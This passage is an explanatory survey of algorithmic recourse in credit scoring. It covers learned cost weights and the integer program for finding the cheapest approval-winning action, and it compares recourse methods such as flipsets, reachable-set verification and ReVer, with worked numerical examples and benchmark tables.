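One possible fix is to have an expert decide which features are harder to change. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) tested this in a pilot study in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. They assigned a difficulty weight to each of five loan features, then showed 20 online workers pairs of plans in which one had the lower weighted distance and the other the lower unweighted distance. The workers chose the plan with the lower weighted distance only 36% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random choice.

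The participants' comments explain why. One would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than borrowed less, but the researchers had weighted the job change as harder. Two others ranked the loan amount as the easiest thing to change, but one ranked credit score second easiest and the other ranked it hardest, so no single set of weights could suit both.

In the main study, Choudhury and colleagues learned separate weights for each of 41 people. In a first interview, each person chose between two plans for each of 25 imagined refusals. In a second interview, they chose between a plan that suited their own weights and one with a lower plain distance. People picked the plan fitted to them 80.2% of the time, and only two of the 41 mostly preferred the other.

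Participants also had limits on the changes they would consider. One ruled out income increases of more than 20% because they would require a new job, and another wouldn't attempt a credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments. A cost function that adds up changes ignores these limits, because a large enough reduction in the change to one feature can always offset an impossible change to another. Choudhury and colleagues therefore suggest a two-stage model in which people first discard plans that exceed a limit and then choose the remaining plan with the lowest weighted distance. The model predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly, but the researchers had designed it using the same participants. Rounding the numbers didn't noticeably affect choices, as people were about as likely to choose a plan that required an income of $5,257.29 as one that required $5,500.

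This is decent evidence for personal weights, but the participants were imagining someone else's finances and didn't have to take any action themselves. Many of them were also recruited through student mailing lists and personal contacts.

The method for learning the weights comes from Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into scores. Each feature f gets a score β_f for how easy it is to change, and the probability that a person finds f easier than g is

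e^(β_f) / (e^(β_f) + e^(β_g)).

The cost of changing f is then −β_f. If someone picks savings over income 73% of the time, for example, savings scores 1 higher.

The problem of a common scale returns here, because adding the same number to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A person's choices therefore determine only the differences between her difficulty values. For savings and income, the values could be −0.5 and 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, or 9.5 and 10.5, and all three pairs would fit her choices equally well. The first pair implies that she enjoys saving, the second that raising her income is three times as hard as saving, and the third that the two are almost equally hard. Weighting a distance by different pairs will lead to different recommended plans, so a further assumption is needed to choose a pair.

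Interviewing every applicant would also be slow, and researchers have started to use AI models as stand-ins. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked popular cost functions and found that those based on the Bradley–Terry model did best, but only when language models supplied extra comparisons.

Such models may not share people's sense of difficulty. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 AI models a version of the car-loan task, using German credit data because the original materials weren't available. The models rated their willingness to carry out 200 plans for 39 refused applicants. All 14 tended to rate more distant plans lower. The rank correlation between closeness and willingness ranged from 0.15 to 0.76 across the models and averaged 0.51.

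This agrees with the human study in direction, but the correlations compare the models' ratings with distance, not with people's ratings. A model that had only learned the conventional assumption that bigger changes are harder would score well on this test, but it would be a poor source of labels for a cost function meant to improve on that assumption.

Offering several plans is another way to cope with not knowing how hard an action is for a particular person. In *INSPIRE*, Yadav and colleagues choose a set of plans so that the easiest one tends to be easy across many possible measures of difficulty. Their method satisfied up to 25.9% more simulated users than the alternatives did. This requires less from the applicant than an interview does, and she can reject a plan without giving her reasons.

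However, personal weights don't help with the audits of young borrowers and of women. Each person's weights come from choices between their own options, so they don't show whether one unit of a woman's effort equals one unit of a man's. An auditor comparing two groups needs a measure that applies to both, such as percentiles, despite their faults. Months of waiting or dollars spent might be better where the auditor can estimate them, because people can at least check whether the estimates are right.

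## How the software finds the cheapest action

Once an auditor has specified the action set and the cost function, recourse becomes an optimisation problem. The software must find the cheapest feasible action that would get a refused applicant approved. Ustun and colleagues use an integer programming solver, which is general-purpose software for minimising a quantity when some of the variables must be whole numbers. The solver either returns the cheapest action or proves that no feasible action would work.

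### An example small enough to solve by hand

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender scores applicants on three features:

score = 1 − 0.5 × cards + 1.5 × savings account − 1 × ever defaulted.

The lender approves anyone who scores 0 or more. An applicant with five credit cards, no savings account and a past default scores 1 − 2.5 + 0 − 1 = −2.5. She can't undo the default, but she can close any number of cards at a cost of 0.1 each and can open a savings account at a cost of 0.25. That gives her 12 options, including doing nothing.

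| Cards closed | Score without account | Cost | Score with account | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −2.0 | 0.10 | −0.5 | 0.35 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.20 | 0.0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Five of the 12 options get her approved. The cheapest is to close two cards and open the account, at a cost of 0.45.

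Real datasets have too many options to list them all. Ustun and colleagues let eight features change in their data on credit card payments. Four of the features are dollar amounts, each with 1,418 to 3,420 possible values, and the eight together have up to 49 quadrillion combinations.

### The integer program, line by line

The program starts from a grid, which is a list of allowed changes for each changeable feature. The applicant's grid for cards is −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5, and her grid for the savings account is just +1. Each allowed change gets an on-off variable, vⱼₖ, which equals 1 if the action uses the k-th change to feature j and 0 if it doesn't. Each feature also gets a variable uⱼ, which equals 1 if the feature stays as it is. The program then minimises the cost subject to four rules:

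1. cost = Σⱼ Σₖ cⱼₖ vⱼₖ
2. Σⱼ wⱼ aⱼ ≥ −⟨w, x⟩
3. aⱼ = Σₖ aⱼₖ vⱼₖ, for every changeable feature j
4. uⱼ + Σₖ vⱼₖ = 1, for every changeable feature j

The first rule adds up the costs of the chosen changes. Each cⱼₖ is a number worked out in advance, such as 0.3 for closing three cards. The solver uses only these numbers, so the cost of changing a feature can rise in any pattern, including the uneven jumps that percentiles produce.

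The second rule requires the new score to reach the threshold. The left side is the number of points gained and the right side is the shortfall, so for this applicant the rule is −0.5 × a(cards) + 1.5 × a(account) ≥ 2.5. In their 2018 workshop paper, Ustun and colleagues left out the minus sign on the right side. Under that version, she would need to gain at least −2.5 points, so changing nothing would satisfy the rule.

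The third rule translates the on-off variables into a change. If the variable for "close two cards" is on, a(cards) is −2. The fourth rule requires exactly one option to be on for each feature, so she can't close two cards and also close three.

Audits use the largest percentile shift in any feature as the cost, so the first rule becomes a separate inequality for each feature: cost ≥ Σₖ cⱼₖ vⱼₖ. Minimising the cost then makes it equal to the largest single term. In the example, closing two cards and opening the account would have a cost of 0.25 instead of 0.45.

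The uⱼ variables make it easy to add more rules. The number of features an action changes is Σⱼ (1 − uⱼ), so an auditor can cap that total or allow at most one change within a group of features.

### How a solver can prove that nothing is cheaper

Solvers typically use a method called branch and bound. They begin with an easier version of the problem, in which an on-off variable can be partly on and an applicant could close 2.4 cards. This version allows every real action plus many impossible ones, so no real action can cost less than the lowest cost it finds. In the example above, that lowest cost is 0.45. Closing two cards and opening the account also costs 0.45, so the solver can stop straight away.

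Usually it has more to do. Suppose the constant in the model were 0.8 instead of 1, so that the applicant scored −2.7 and needed 2.7 points:

1. The easier version opens the account and closes 2.4 cards, for 0.49. No real action can cost less.
2. Since 2.4 cards is impossible, the solver splits the problem in two. If she closes at most two cards, she gains at most 2.5 points even with the account, so the solver discards that branch.
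3. If she closes at least three, the easier version closes three and opens 0.8 of an account, for 0.50. The solver splits again. Without the account, closing all five cards gains only 2.5 points, so that branch goes too. With the account, the cheapest choice is to close three cards, for 0.55.
4. No branches remain, so 0.55 is the lowest possible cost.

At each split, the solver can discard many actions without checking each one, so it can handle quadrillions of combinations.

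The same procedure can also prove that no action works. Suppose a past default subtracted 3 points instead of 1, with the constant back at 1. The applicant would score −4.5, and closing every card and opening the account would gain her only 4 points. Even the easier version of the problem would then have no solution, so the real problem would have none either.

Ustun and colleagues report that CPLEX, a commercial solver from IBM, found the optimum or proved that there was none in under 0.1 seconds per person on a computer with a 2.6 GHz processor and 16 GB of memory. They also used two shortcuts, one of which was to tell the solver that the options for a feature form an ordered list, so that it could split the list into "at most two" and "at least three" instead of handling each option separately.

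The other shortcut is to delete changes that would lower the score, such as getting a sixth card. This is harmless when features move independently, because such a change takes effort and only loses points. It can go wrong when rules link the features. If housing weren't locked in the German credit model, a tenant who bought a house would have to lose the points for renting. If the software had deleted that loss, it could never suggest going from renting to owning.

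### What the grid can miss

Income and debt can take almost any value, but the program only checks the values on its grid, so it can miss an action between two grid points that would get the applicant approved.

Searching only a grid of values can't make the program wrongly report that an applicant has no recourse if the model is linear, the features move independently, and the grid includes the end points of each feature's range. Her score is highest when every feature is at its most favourable value, which in a linear model is always an end point. If that combination falls short, so does every combination between the grid points.

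The paper's formal proposition is only that the program finds no solution when the person has no recourse. This is trivially true of any grid, since a grid only removes options. An auditor needs the converse, that a person has no recourse when the program finds no solution, and the proof establishes this too.

The guarantee fails when a rule ties features together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an applicant can put up to $1,000 each into savings and a pension, but has only $1,500 in total. Each $1,000 is worth 1 point, and she needs 1.4 points. If the grid has only the end points, she can fill just one account and gain 1 point, because filling both would exceed her budget. The program would report that she has no recourse, although putting $1,000 in one account and $500 in the other would gain her 1.5 points.

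A grid can also make the cheapest action look more expensive than it is. For costs of the form cₓ‖a‖, Ustun and colleagues show that the error is at most

cₓ × √(Σⱼ δⱼ²),

where δⱼ is the largest gap between neighbouring grid values for feature j. The argument is to take the true cheapest action and round each change to the next grid value in the direction that adds points. The result still wins approval and no feature has moved by more than one gap. (This also relies on the end points being there, and on the features moving independently.) In the credit card data, the four dollar amounts have gaps of about $5, so rounding them adds at most √(4 × 5²) = $10 to the length of the action. Other grids are coarser. Monthly income in the *Give Me Some Credit* data has 101 values between $0 and $23,000, an average of $230 apart.

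The paper includes a version of the program that needs no grid for continuous features, but this version works only with linear cost functions, which rules out both percentile functions. Limiting how many features an action changes is also awkward, because the program would have to link a continuous change to an on-off variable through an arbitrary large number, which tends to produce loose bounds and rounding problems in the solver.

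### From one action to a flipset

A single recommendation may be useless for reasons that only the applicant knows, so the software offers several. After finding the cheapest action, it adds a rule that excludes that combination of features and solves the program again. If S is the set of features that the last action changed, the rule is

Σ_{j∈S} (1 − uⱼ) + Σ_{j∉S} uⱼ ≤ d − 1.

The left side counts the features that the old and new actions both change or both leave alone. With d features, a count of d would mean that the two actions change exactly the same combination of features, so the rule limits the count to d − 1.

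On the worked example, with its original constant of 1, the procedure runs like this:

1. The cheapest action closes two cards and opens the account, for 0.45. It changes both features, so the software excludes actions that change both.
2. The cheapest action left is to close all five cards, for 0.50. The software excludes actions that change only the number of cards.
3. The only change left is to open the account alone. This gains 1.5 of the 2.5 points she needs, so the program has no solution and the procedure stops.

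Her flipset has two items, one for each combination of features that can get her approved. Each item gives only the cheapest action for its combination, so the flipset leaves out other actions that would also work, such as closing three cards and opening the account.

In the formula, d has to count only the changeable features, because the 2019 program has on-off variables only for those. Here d is 2. If a programmer used 3, to include the default, the first rule would exclude nothing and the software would return the same action again.

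Ustun and colleagues suggest that the number of items could measure how much flexibility a model gives a person. But the count can overstate that flexibility because the rule excludes only exact repeats. If opening an account were enough by itself, opening an account and closing a card would still qualify as another item, even though closing the card is unnecessary.

### A published flipset

The table rearranges the flipset that Ustun and colleagues produced for one person in the credit card data, whom their most accurate model had refused. The software found all five items in a second or less.

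| Item | Most recent payment | Months with zero balance, out of the last six | Months with low spending, out of the last six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 → $790 | | |
| 2 | $0 → $515 | 1 → 2 | |
| 3 | | 1 → 4 | |
| 4 | $0 → $775 | | 6 → 5 |
| 5 | $0 → $500 | 1 → 2 | 6 → 5 |

Because the model is linear, we can use this table to calculate how much of one change can replace another. Items 1 and 2 show that one more month with a zero balance is worth about $275 of payment. Two extra months would be worth only $550, less than the $790 required, so item 3 includes three. One fewer month of low spending is worth about $15.

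So items 4 and 5 are barely distinguishable from items 1 and 2. If a person can't find $790, an option that requires $775 and a change in her spending habits is unlikely to help her. In practice, the five items give her only three options. A stricter rule could exclude any action that contains an earlier one, but it would also remove item 2, which is the useful compromise between paying and waiting.

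Anyone who collects flipsets can do the same arithmetic. The paper acknowledges that lenders may refuse to issue flipsets for fear that people will reconstruct the model. To judge this risk, it suggests calculating the minimum number of actions someone would need to see to reconstruct it.

### Changes that the flipset doesn't mention

A flipset lists only the features to change. Ustun and colleagues state in the 2018 version that these changes guarantee approval "so long as other features do not change", and in the 2019 paper they call such flipsets "abridged". A person may make every listed change and still be refused because she unknowingly changed something the list left out.

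This could happen to the applicant with five cards. Suppose the model also subtracts 0.2 points for each recent application for credit. She has made none, so neither item in her flipset involves applications. She closes two cards and opens the account, which would bring her score to exactly 0, but in the meantime she also applies to another lender to compare rates. Her score is now −0.2, and the model refuses her again.

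The cheapest action is especially vulnerable to this because the solver minimizes cost, and any points beyond the threshold would usually add to it. Slow actions also leave more time for things to go wrong. Item 3 in the table above takes at least three months, during which the person will presumably keep using her credit card.

Ustun and colleagues propose two remedies. The lender can add a list of the other features that must stay the same or change in a particular way, or the software can look for actions with a margin of safety, which only requires a higher target in the second rule of the program. With a target of 0.5, the applicant would have to close three cards instead of two, and the cost would rise from 0.45 to 0.55. She could then make two applications elsewhere and still get the loan, but a third would lead to a refusal.

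A list requires less work from the applicant, but it reveals more of the model, and she may not be able to keep everything on it constant. A margin makes her do extra work that may turn out to be unnecessary. The better choice for her depends on how likely the hidden features are to change, which neither version of the paper measures.

### The actionable-recourse package

The method is available as a free Python package, *actionable-recourse*, for linear models only. PyPI's *actionable-recourse* page, on the public index of Python software, shows three main components:

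- **ActionSet** reads a table of data and sets a range and a step size for every feature. The user then adds constraints, for example that education can only go up. A command called `align` tells it which direction of change raises the score for each feature.
- **Flipset** takes one person, an action set and a model, and lists up to a chosen number of actions.
- **RecourseAuditor** solves the program for a whole dataset and reports whether each refused person has recourse and at what cost.

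The user needs either CPLEX, which is free for students and academics, or Python-MIP, a free interface to several solvers. Python-MIP's *Introduction* says the default installation includes CBC, an open-source branch-and-bound solver.

The package's example needs checking before use. The version on PyPI is missing the line that trains the model. The Ecosyste.ms page for *actionable-recourse*, which tracks the project's repository, has a fuller copy, but its constraints differ from the paper's. That copy fixes "Married" but not "Single" and lets the total months overdue vary within a range, whereas the paper fixes all three.

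The package also appears to be dormant. When Ecosyste.ms checked the repository in March 2024, nobody had updated it since January 2021. Its current version, 1.0.1, dates from the time of Python 3.7, while PyPI now lists Python-MIP at version 2.0.2, which needs Python 3.8 or later. The package will probably need some repair before anyone can use it today. Ustun's group has a newer package on PyPI, *reachml*, which tests for recourse under any kind of model.

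### How other searches compare

The integer program needs the weights of a linear model. Most other methods work on more kinds of model but don't prove that the action they find is optimal. Gradient methods, such as that of Wachter and colleagues, adjust the features step by step. Others sample random changes or start from people the model approved.

*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 methods on the same data and models. It cites the integer program but doesn't test it. The table shows six of the methods on 50 refused people from the *Give Me Some Credit* data. DiCE and PROBE are both gradient methods; DiCE looks for varied options, and PROBE adds a margin of safety. Growing Spheres samples at random from a widening region around the person. EMC-COLS, by Yadav and colleagues, improves a set of candidate plans step by step, and FACE looks for a path through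 the data to an approved person. The times are the published totals divided by 50.

| Method | Valid, linear model | Inputs changed, linear model | Seconds per person, linear model | Valid, neural network | Seconds per person, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 100% | 7.7 | 0.02 | 70% | 0.75 |
| DiCE | 100% | 7.2 | 5.7 | 100% | 7.0 |
| PROBE | 100% | 20.0 | 0.38 | 50% | 15.3 |
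| Growing Spheres | 100% | 2.5 | 0.12 | 100% | 0.11 |
| EMC-COLS | 100% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 100% | 2.3 |
| FACE | 86% | 5.9 | 0.02 | 90% | 0.02 |

Ustun and colleagues reported a time of 0.1 seconds, which would be reasonably fast in this comparison, though they used a different computer, different data and a commercial solver. Speed is therefore not a strong reason to prefer a gradient search on a linear model.

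A method can score 100% for validity even if nobody could follow its recommendations. The benchmark counts a recommendation as valid if it flips the prediction, and none of its standard measures checks whether the person could carry it out. PROBE, ClaPROAR, RBR and ROAR changed all 20 of the model's inputs, including sex and age group, which Ahmed and colleagues describe as strictly immutable.

The benchmark also shows that a search can fail even when a valid change exists. On the Adult data, where the task is to predict high incomes from US census records, the Wachter method found valid changes for only 68% of refused people, even though the model was linear. EMC-COLS found them for everyone. An auditor who relied on the Wachter method's gradient search would have wrongly reported that about a third of these people had no way to flip the prediction. Each test covered 50 people, so small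 differences in the table could be noise, but this difference is too large to be.

Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues directly compared the integer program with ten other methods in *CARLA* (2021). It did surprisingly badly on logistic regression, a kind of linear model. It succeeded for 52% of refused people in the Adult data and 39% in *Give Me Some Credit*, taking an average of 10.5 and 3.4 seconds respectively. Growing Spheres succeeded for everyone in about a hundredth of a second.

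In the Adult data, the integer program found a change that left sex, age and race alone for barely half of the people, even though it is an exact method. Growing Spheres, which guesses at random, found one for at least 90%. A correct solver should fail for any refused people who really had no recourse, and part of the other methods' success came from breaking constraints. The Wachter method, which had no way to lock features in this test, broke an average of 0.94 constraints per person. But Growing Spheres broke only 0.10 per person, so broken constraints can't explain why it did so much better than the integer program.

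One possible explanation is that the integer program kept features within a limited range while the random search went outside it. Another is that the benchmark ran the software incorrectly. The integer program broke an average of 0.13 constraints per person, which should be impossible if the fixed features were properly locked. The slow times could come from using a different solver or from listing several actions per person. I wouldn't judge the method by these figures, which are now hard to recheck. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / carla-recourse/CARLA issues and pull requests* page lists open complaints that CARLA fails to install and that the integer program's package, `recourse`, is missing.

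The program did do well in one respect, because it changed few features and few of those changes were unnecessary. In the Adult data, Pawelczyk and colleagues could undo an average of 0.67 of its changes per person without losing the approval, compared with 3.94 for Growing Spheres.

For nonlinear models, CARLA fits a linear model around each person and runs the integer program on that. This succeeded for 28% of refused people in the Adult data and 7% in *Give Me Some Credit*. Ustun and colleagues had warned that such an approximation might find actions but could never prove that none exist, since the proof would apply only to the approximation.

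Exact searches also exist for more complicated models. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes one called MACE, which uses tools for proving that software is correct. It is designed to find the nearest change that would reverse a refusal for any person, under many kinds of model, and to prove that no nearer change would work. Exact methods are hard to use on large models because the time they need can grow exponentially with the size of the model, as Ahmed and colleagues note.

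## Applicants for whom no action works

A prediction is fixed if the person has no feasible action that would change it. A refused applicant with a fixed prediction will be refused again whatever she does, for as long as the lender uses the model.

Changing a single weight can create fixed refusals. When the weight of a past default in the card-and-savings model went from −1 to −3, the applicant's score fell to −4.5, and they could gain at most 4 points. The best possible profile for anyone who has defaulted, with no cards and a savings account, scores 1 + 1.5 − 3 = −0.5. The lender has in effect stopped lending to anyone with a past default, although the scorecard contains no such rule.

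Raising the threshold can have the same effect. With the original weight of −1, a person with a past default can score at most 1.5 points, so a lender who raised the threshold from 0 to 2 would shut out the same people.

### When a linear model guarantees recourse

Ustun and colleagues prove three short results about linear models that approve some people and refuse others:

1. If people can change every feature, everyone has recourse. Pick any profile x′ that the model approves. A refused person with features x can take the action x′ − x, which gives her that profile.
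2. If features have no limits, one changeable feature is enough, as mentioned earlier. Changing feature j by −⟨w, x⟩/wⱼ brings a refused person's score to zero.
3. If features have limits, a single immutable feature can deny some people recourse. Suppose a model gives one point for each of d changeable yes-or-no features, subtracts two points for an immutable one, and requires d points for approval. Anyone with the immutable feature can reach d − 2 points at most.

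The first result holds only if people can move every feature to any value, so it fails for features that can change in only one direction. Kothari and colleagues give an example with 150 past borrowers and two features, whether a person has applied before and whether she is 60 or older. Both can go from "no" to "yes" but not back. Most borrowers repaid in every group except the older reapplicants, of whom 27 defaulted and 15 repaid. The most accurate model therefore refuses those 42 people and approves everyone else. None of the 42 can become younger or become a first-time applicant again, so no action would get any of them approved, including the 15 who would repay.

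When features move independently, checking a person's best possible score covers all these cases. It also shows how large a fixed penalty can be before it denies people recourse. In the card-and-savings model, the constant and the changeable features together contribute at most 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 points. A penalty of up to 2.5 for a past default would therefore leave everyone with recourse, but any larger penalty would deny it to everyone who has defaulted.

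Ustun and colleagues describe a case where even the best possible model produces fixed refusals. Suppose there are three yes-or-no features, and a person who has k of them repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(2.5 − k)). That is 62% for people with all three and 38% for people with two, so the most accurate rule is to approve only people with all three. If one of the features is immutable, the model will always refuse anyone who lacks it, even though 38% of those with the other two would repay.

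### An audit of 30,000 credit card holders

Ordinary choices in building a model can also produce, by accident, refusals that applicants cannot reverse. Ustun and colleagues used 16 features from data on 30,000 credit card holders to predict who would default on their next payment. They assumed people could change only their education and their spending and payment patterns.

They trained logistic regression models with nine strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that helps stop a model from fitting noise. The kind they used sets many weights to exactly zero, so a stronger penalty leaves fewer features in the model.

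The strength of the penalty had little effect on the models' error. With a weak penalty, everyone had recourse. As the penalty grew, the models dropped features that people could have changed, and some people lost recourse. Among those who still had it, the median size of the change they needed, measured by the largest percentile shift, rose from 0.20 to 0.39. This increase understates the harm because the median excludes people who lost recourse.

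The researchers compared audits in which a given feature was locked with audits in which it was free, and so traced the problem to the indicator of whether a person had *ever* defaulted.

A developer who picked the model with the lowest error could have left some people without recourse, even though an almost equally accurate model gave it to everyone. Ustun and colleagues don't claim that regularisation generally reduces recourse. On other data, a strong penalty might remove the immutable feature and increase recourse.

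### Listing everything a person can reach

The integer program can prove that an applicant has no recourse, but only under a linear model. Kothari and colleagues developed a test for any kind of model. They call the task recourse verification, and it has three possible answers:

- **Yes:** the method has found a feasible action that wins approval.
- **No:** the method has proved that no feasible action does.
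- **Abstain:** the method has established neither.

Checking whether an applicant has any feasible action that would reverse the refusal is easier in one respect than finding the least demanding one, because the check can stop at the first action that works. But showing that no action works requires ruling out every feasible action.

Their method begins with the person's reachable set, which contains every profile she can arrive at through feasible actions:

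R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}.

The auditor then runs the model on each of these profiles. The applicant with five cards has 12 reachable profiles, one for each of her options. The original model approves five of them, so she has recourse. If a past default weighs −3, the model approves none of them and she has no recourse.

An integer programming solver builds the list:

1. The list starts with the person's current profile.
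2. The solver finds the smallest feasible action that it hasn't already used.
3. The program adds the resulting profile to the list and excludes that action from the next search.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the solver proves that no actions are left.

These steps don't involve the model, so an auditor can build the list once and use it to test any number of models, including ones whose inner workings she can't see.

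The main difficulty is that reachable sets grow exponentially with the number of features. Kothari and colleagues therefore list the possible settings for each group of linked features separately, then combine the lists. Their version of *Give Me Some Credit* has 13 changeable features in five such groups, with at most 6, 4, 3, 3 and 2 settings. The program therefore lists at most 18 settings to cover up to 432 profiles.

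If the full list would still take too long, the auditor can stop early. One approved profile on a partial list is enough for a "yes". If the model refuses every profile on it, the method has to abstain, and the auditor can complete the list for that person only.

Sometimes she doesn't need to query the model at all. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 people who repaid, and the applicant could reach the profiles of 50 of them. If the model wrongly refuses only 40 of the 1,000, it must approve at least 10 of those 50, so she has recourse. In general, every model gives a person recourse if

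false negative rate < (repayers in her reachable set) / (all repayers),

where the false negative rate is the share of repayers whom the model refuses.

The condition for this guarantee is hard to meet. The models that Kothari and colleagues tested were wrong about 23% to 29% of people. If a model refused a quarter of all repayers, the guarantee would cover only applicants who could reach the profiles of more than a quarter of all repayers. An applicant who doesn't meet the condition may still have recourse, but the auditor has to query the model to find out.

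The group's Python package, *reachml*, implements the method and can also check whether a change recommended by another method is feasible. This check works for continuous features such as exact income, but the full list requires features with a finite number of values. For the list, income has to be converted into a few yes-or-no features, such as "at least $5,000 a month".

### Impossible advice and missed advice

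Kothari and colleagues used reachable sets to check for two kinds of failure in the 2019 integer programming software and in DiCE, the gradient method that searches for varied options. A loophole is a recommendation that breaks the rules on what people can change. A blindspot is a failure to find any action for someone who has recourse.

The experiments used logistic regression, XGBoost and random forests on three lending datasets. XGBoost and random forests usually combine many decision trees. One dataset, *heloc*, covers 5,842 people with home-equity credit lines. All percentages below are shares of the people the model refused.

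| Dataset | Model | No recourse | Loopholes, 2019 software | Loopholes, DiCE | Blindspots, DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | Logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.1% | 34.4% | 21.0% |
| heloc | XGBoost | 22.3% | – | 42.1% | 21.1% |
| heloc | Random forest | 31.3% | – | 29.5% | 19.8% |
| German | Logistic regression | 7.4% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 0.9% |
| German | XGBoost | 7.1% | – | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| German | Random forest | 28.6% | – | 24.0% | 3.4% |
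| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 15.6% | 40.7% | 34.6% | 4.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 16.5% | – | 34.7% | 5.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Random forest | 0.2% | – | 57.7% | 2.3% |

The 2019 software works only with linear models, so most of its column is empty. On *heloc*, it gave feasible advice to 44.8% of refused people. Another 33.0% had recourse but received impossible advice. A further 8.1% had no recourse and also received impossible advice. For the remaining 14.1%, the software correctly indicated that no action would work.

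In this test, the loopholes arose because the software could not enforce rules that link features. For example, it could recommend cutting credit card balances below 20% of the limit while leaving them above 50%, or carrying a balance on three accounts while holding only two. A borrower who ignored the contradiction and cut her balances would have a different profile from the one the software had tested, so the model might refuse her again.

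On the *Give Me Some Credit* dataset, the software correctly identified who had recourse in every case, but it recommended impossible actions to 40.7% of refused people. A method can therefore reliably count the people without recourse and still give unreliable advice to the rest.

The software also missed an action that would have worked for 1.3% of refused people in the German data. This is odd for an exact method, and the likely reason is how it treated age. In these data, an extra year at the same address also makes the applicant a year older. If the software held age fixed, it would have missed people who could win approval partly by getting older.

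DiCE's failures were harder to interpret because it gave the same error message whether or not recourse existed. It found no recourse for 42.7% of the people whom XGBoost refused on *heloc*, and suggested trying different settings. About half of those people did have recourse.

Ignoring some of the rules makes recourse look more common than it is. On *heloc* with logistic regression, the 2019 software found an action for 99.9% of refused people when it enforced only locked features and valid values. Adding rules for features that can change in only one direction reduced this to 85.9%, and the true figure under all the rules was 77.8%. (The paper's text gives the second figure as about 99%, but its table gives 85.9%.) Simple rules were therefore enough to identify most of the people without recourse, contrary to the paper's claim that fixed predictions appear only under complex rules.

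The exact percentages of applicants without recourse depend on the constraints being correct. For *Give Me Some Credit*, the paper's table of constraints allows the number of loans only to increase, while the accompanying list allows it only to decrease. If the program applied both, no applicant could change their number of loans, and the percentages may be too high.

### Why the figure for XGBoost changed

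*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), a later paper from the same group, reports different figures for XGBoost. On *heloc*, 53.1% of the people the model refused had no recourse, compared with 22.3% in the table above. On the other two datasets, the paper reports 11.8% instead of 7.1% for German and 11.5% instead of 16.5% for *Give Me Some Credit*.

The likeliest explanation is that the researchers trained a different XGBoost model. The constraints are probably not the reason, because the results for logistic regression and random forests match to the decimal on all three datasets, which would be unlikely if the data or constraints had changed. In the earlier paper, XGBoost performed almost identically to logistic regression, with scores of 0.7880 and 0.7882 on one measure of accuracy for *heloc*. Its settings may have kept it close to a linear model, and the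 later version may have been more flexible.

If this is right, retraining the same type of model on the same data can more than double the share of refused applicants for whom no action works. An audit result then applies only to the model tested, so a lender who retrains has to repeat the audit.

### Certifying people who are not in the data

Listing reachable sets for everyone in a dataset doesn't cover people who apply later. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whole regions of possible applicants, such as all single women aged 30, whatever their finances. The paper calls a region responsive if everyone in it has recourse and confined if nobody does, though many regions are neither.

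Their method, ReVer, proves that a region is confined by deriving a contradiction. In the card-and-savings model with a weight of −3, take the region of everyone with a past default. If any of them could win approval, their new profile would have to satisfy all of these conditions:

- 1 − 0.5 × cards + 1.5 × savings account − 3 × ever defaulted ≥ 0
- cards ≥ 0
- savings account ≤ 1
- ever defaulted = 1

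Substituting the last three into the first gives −0.5 ≥ 0, which is false, so nobody in the region has recourse. The proof doesn't require checking individual applicants.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a proof exists for linear conditions. If they have no solution, some weighted combination of them produces a contradiction. ReVer searches for the weights and the region's limits at the same time, and returns the largest confined region it can find. It can then exclude that region and search for another.

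The lemma assumes that features can take fractional values, such as half a credit card. A separate proof for every combination of whole-number values would avoid this assumption, but *heloc* has over four trillion combinations. Lawless and colleagues prove that for many common rules, allowing fractions doesn't change whether anyone in the region has recourse. This result covers all but two of the rules for *heloc*, so ReVer has to check only four cases.

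The main experiment used two credit datasets and one on Twitter bots. The researchers trained a logistic regression model on half of each dataset, defined regions by fixed characteristics, and compared ReVer's proofs with an audit of the people in the training data.

| Dataset | Regions tested | Everyone has recourse, proved by ReVer | Everyone appears to have recourse, from training data | Wrongly passed | Wrongly passed, with someone stuck in the other half |
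|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | 155 | 54.2% | 91.6% | 37.4% | 1.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 715 | 60.1% | 72.2% | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Twitter bots | 20 | 25.0% | 40.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

On *heloc*, the audit of known people wrongly passed more than a third of the regions, but the last column shows that very few of those mistakes affected anyone in the held-out half of the data. A region fails ReVer's test if even one conceivable combination of features is stuck, and perhaps nobody will ever have that combination. However, the held-out half contains fewer than 3,000 people, and a lender may apply a model to millions.

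Testing 100 random profiles from each region was a decent substitute for ReVer. It wrongly passed 12.3% of the regions on *heloc* and none on the other two datasets. But ReVer took an average of only 4.7 seconds per region on *heloc* and under 0.2 seconds on the others, so there is little reason to use random testing if the model is linear. ReVer doesn't yet work for other kinds of model.

ReVer can also audit a model when the data behind it are secret. Lawless and colleagues applied it to a public scoring system that Pennsylvania developed for sentencing. The system uses 37 features to predict reoffending and counts anyone with fewer than 5 points as low-risk. They held only age and sex fixed, so even a person's entire criminal record could change. Two groups could still never count as low-risk. Lawless and colleagues give men aged 21 to 25 as an example of a confined region, and Cheon and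 colleagues report that the score treats all men under 21 as likely reoffenders whatever their record.

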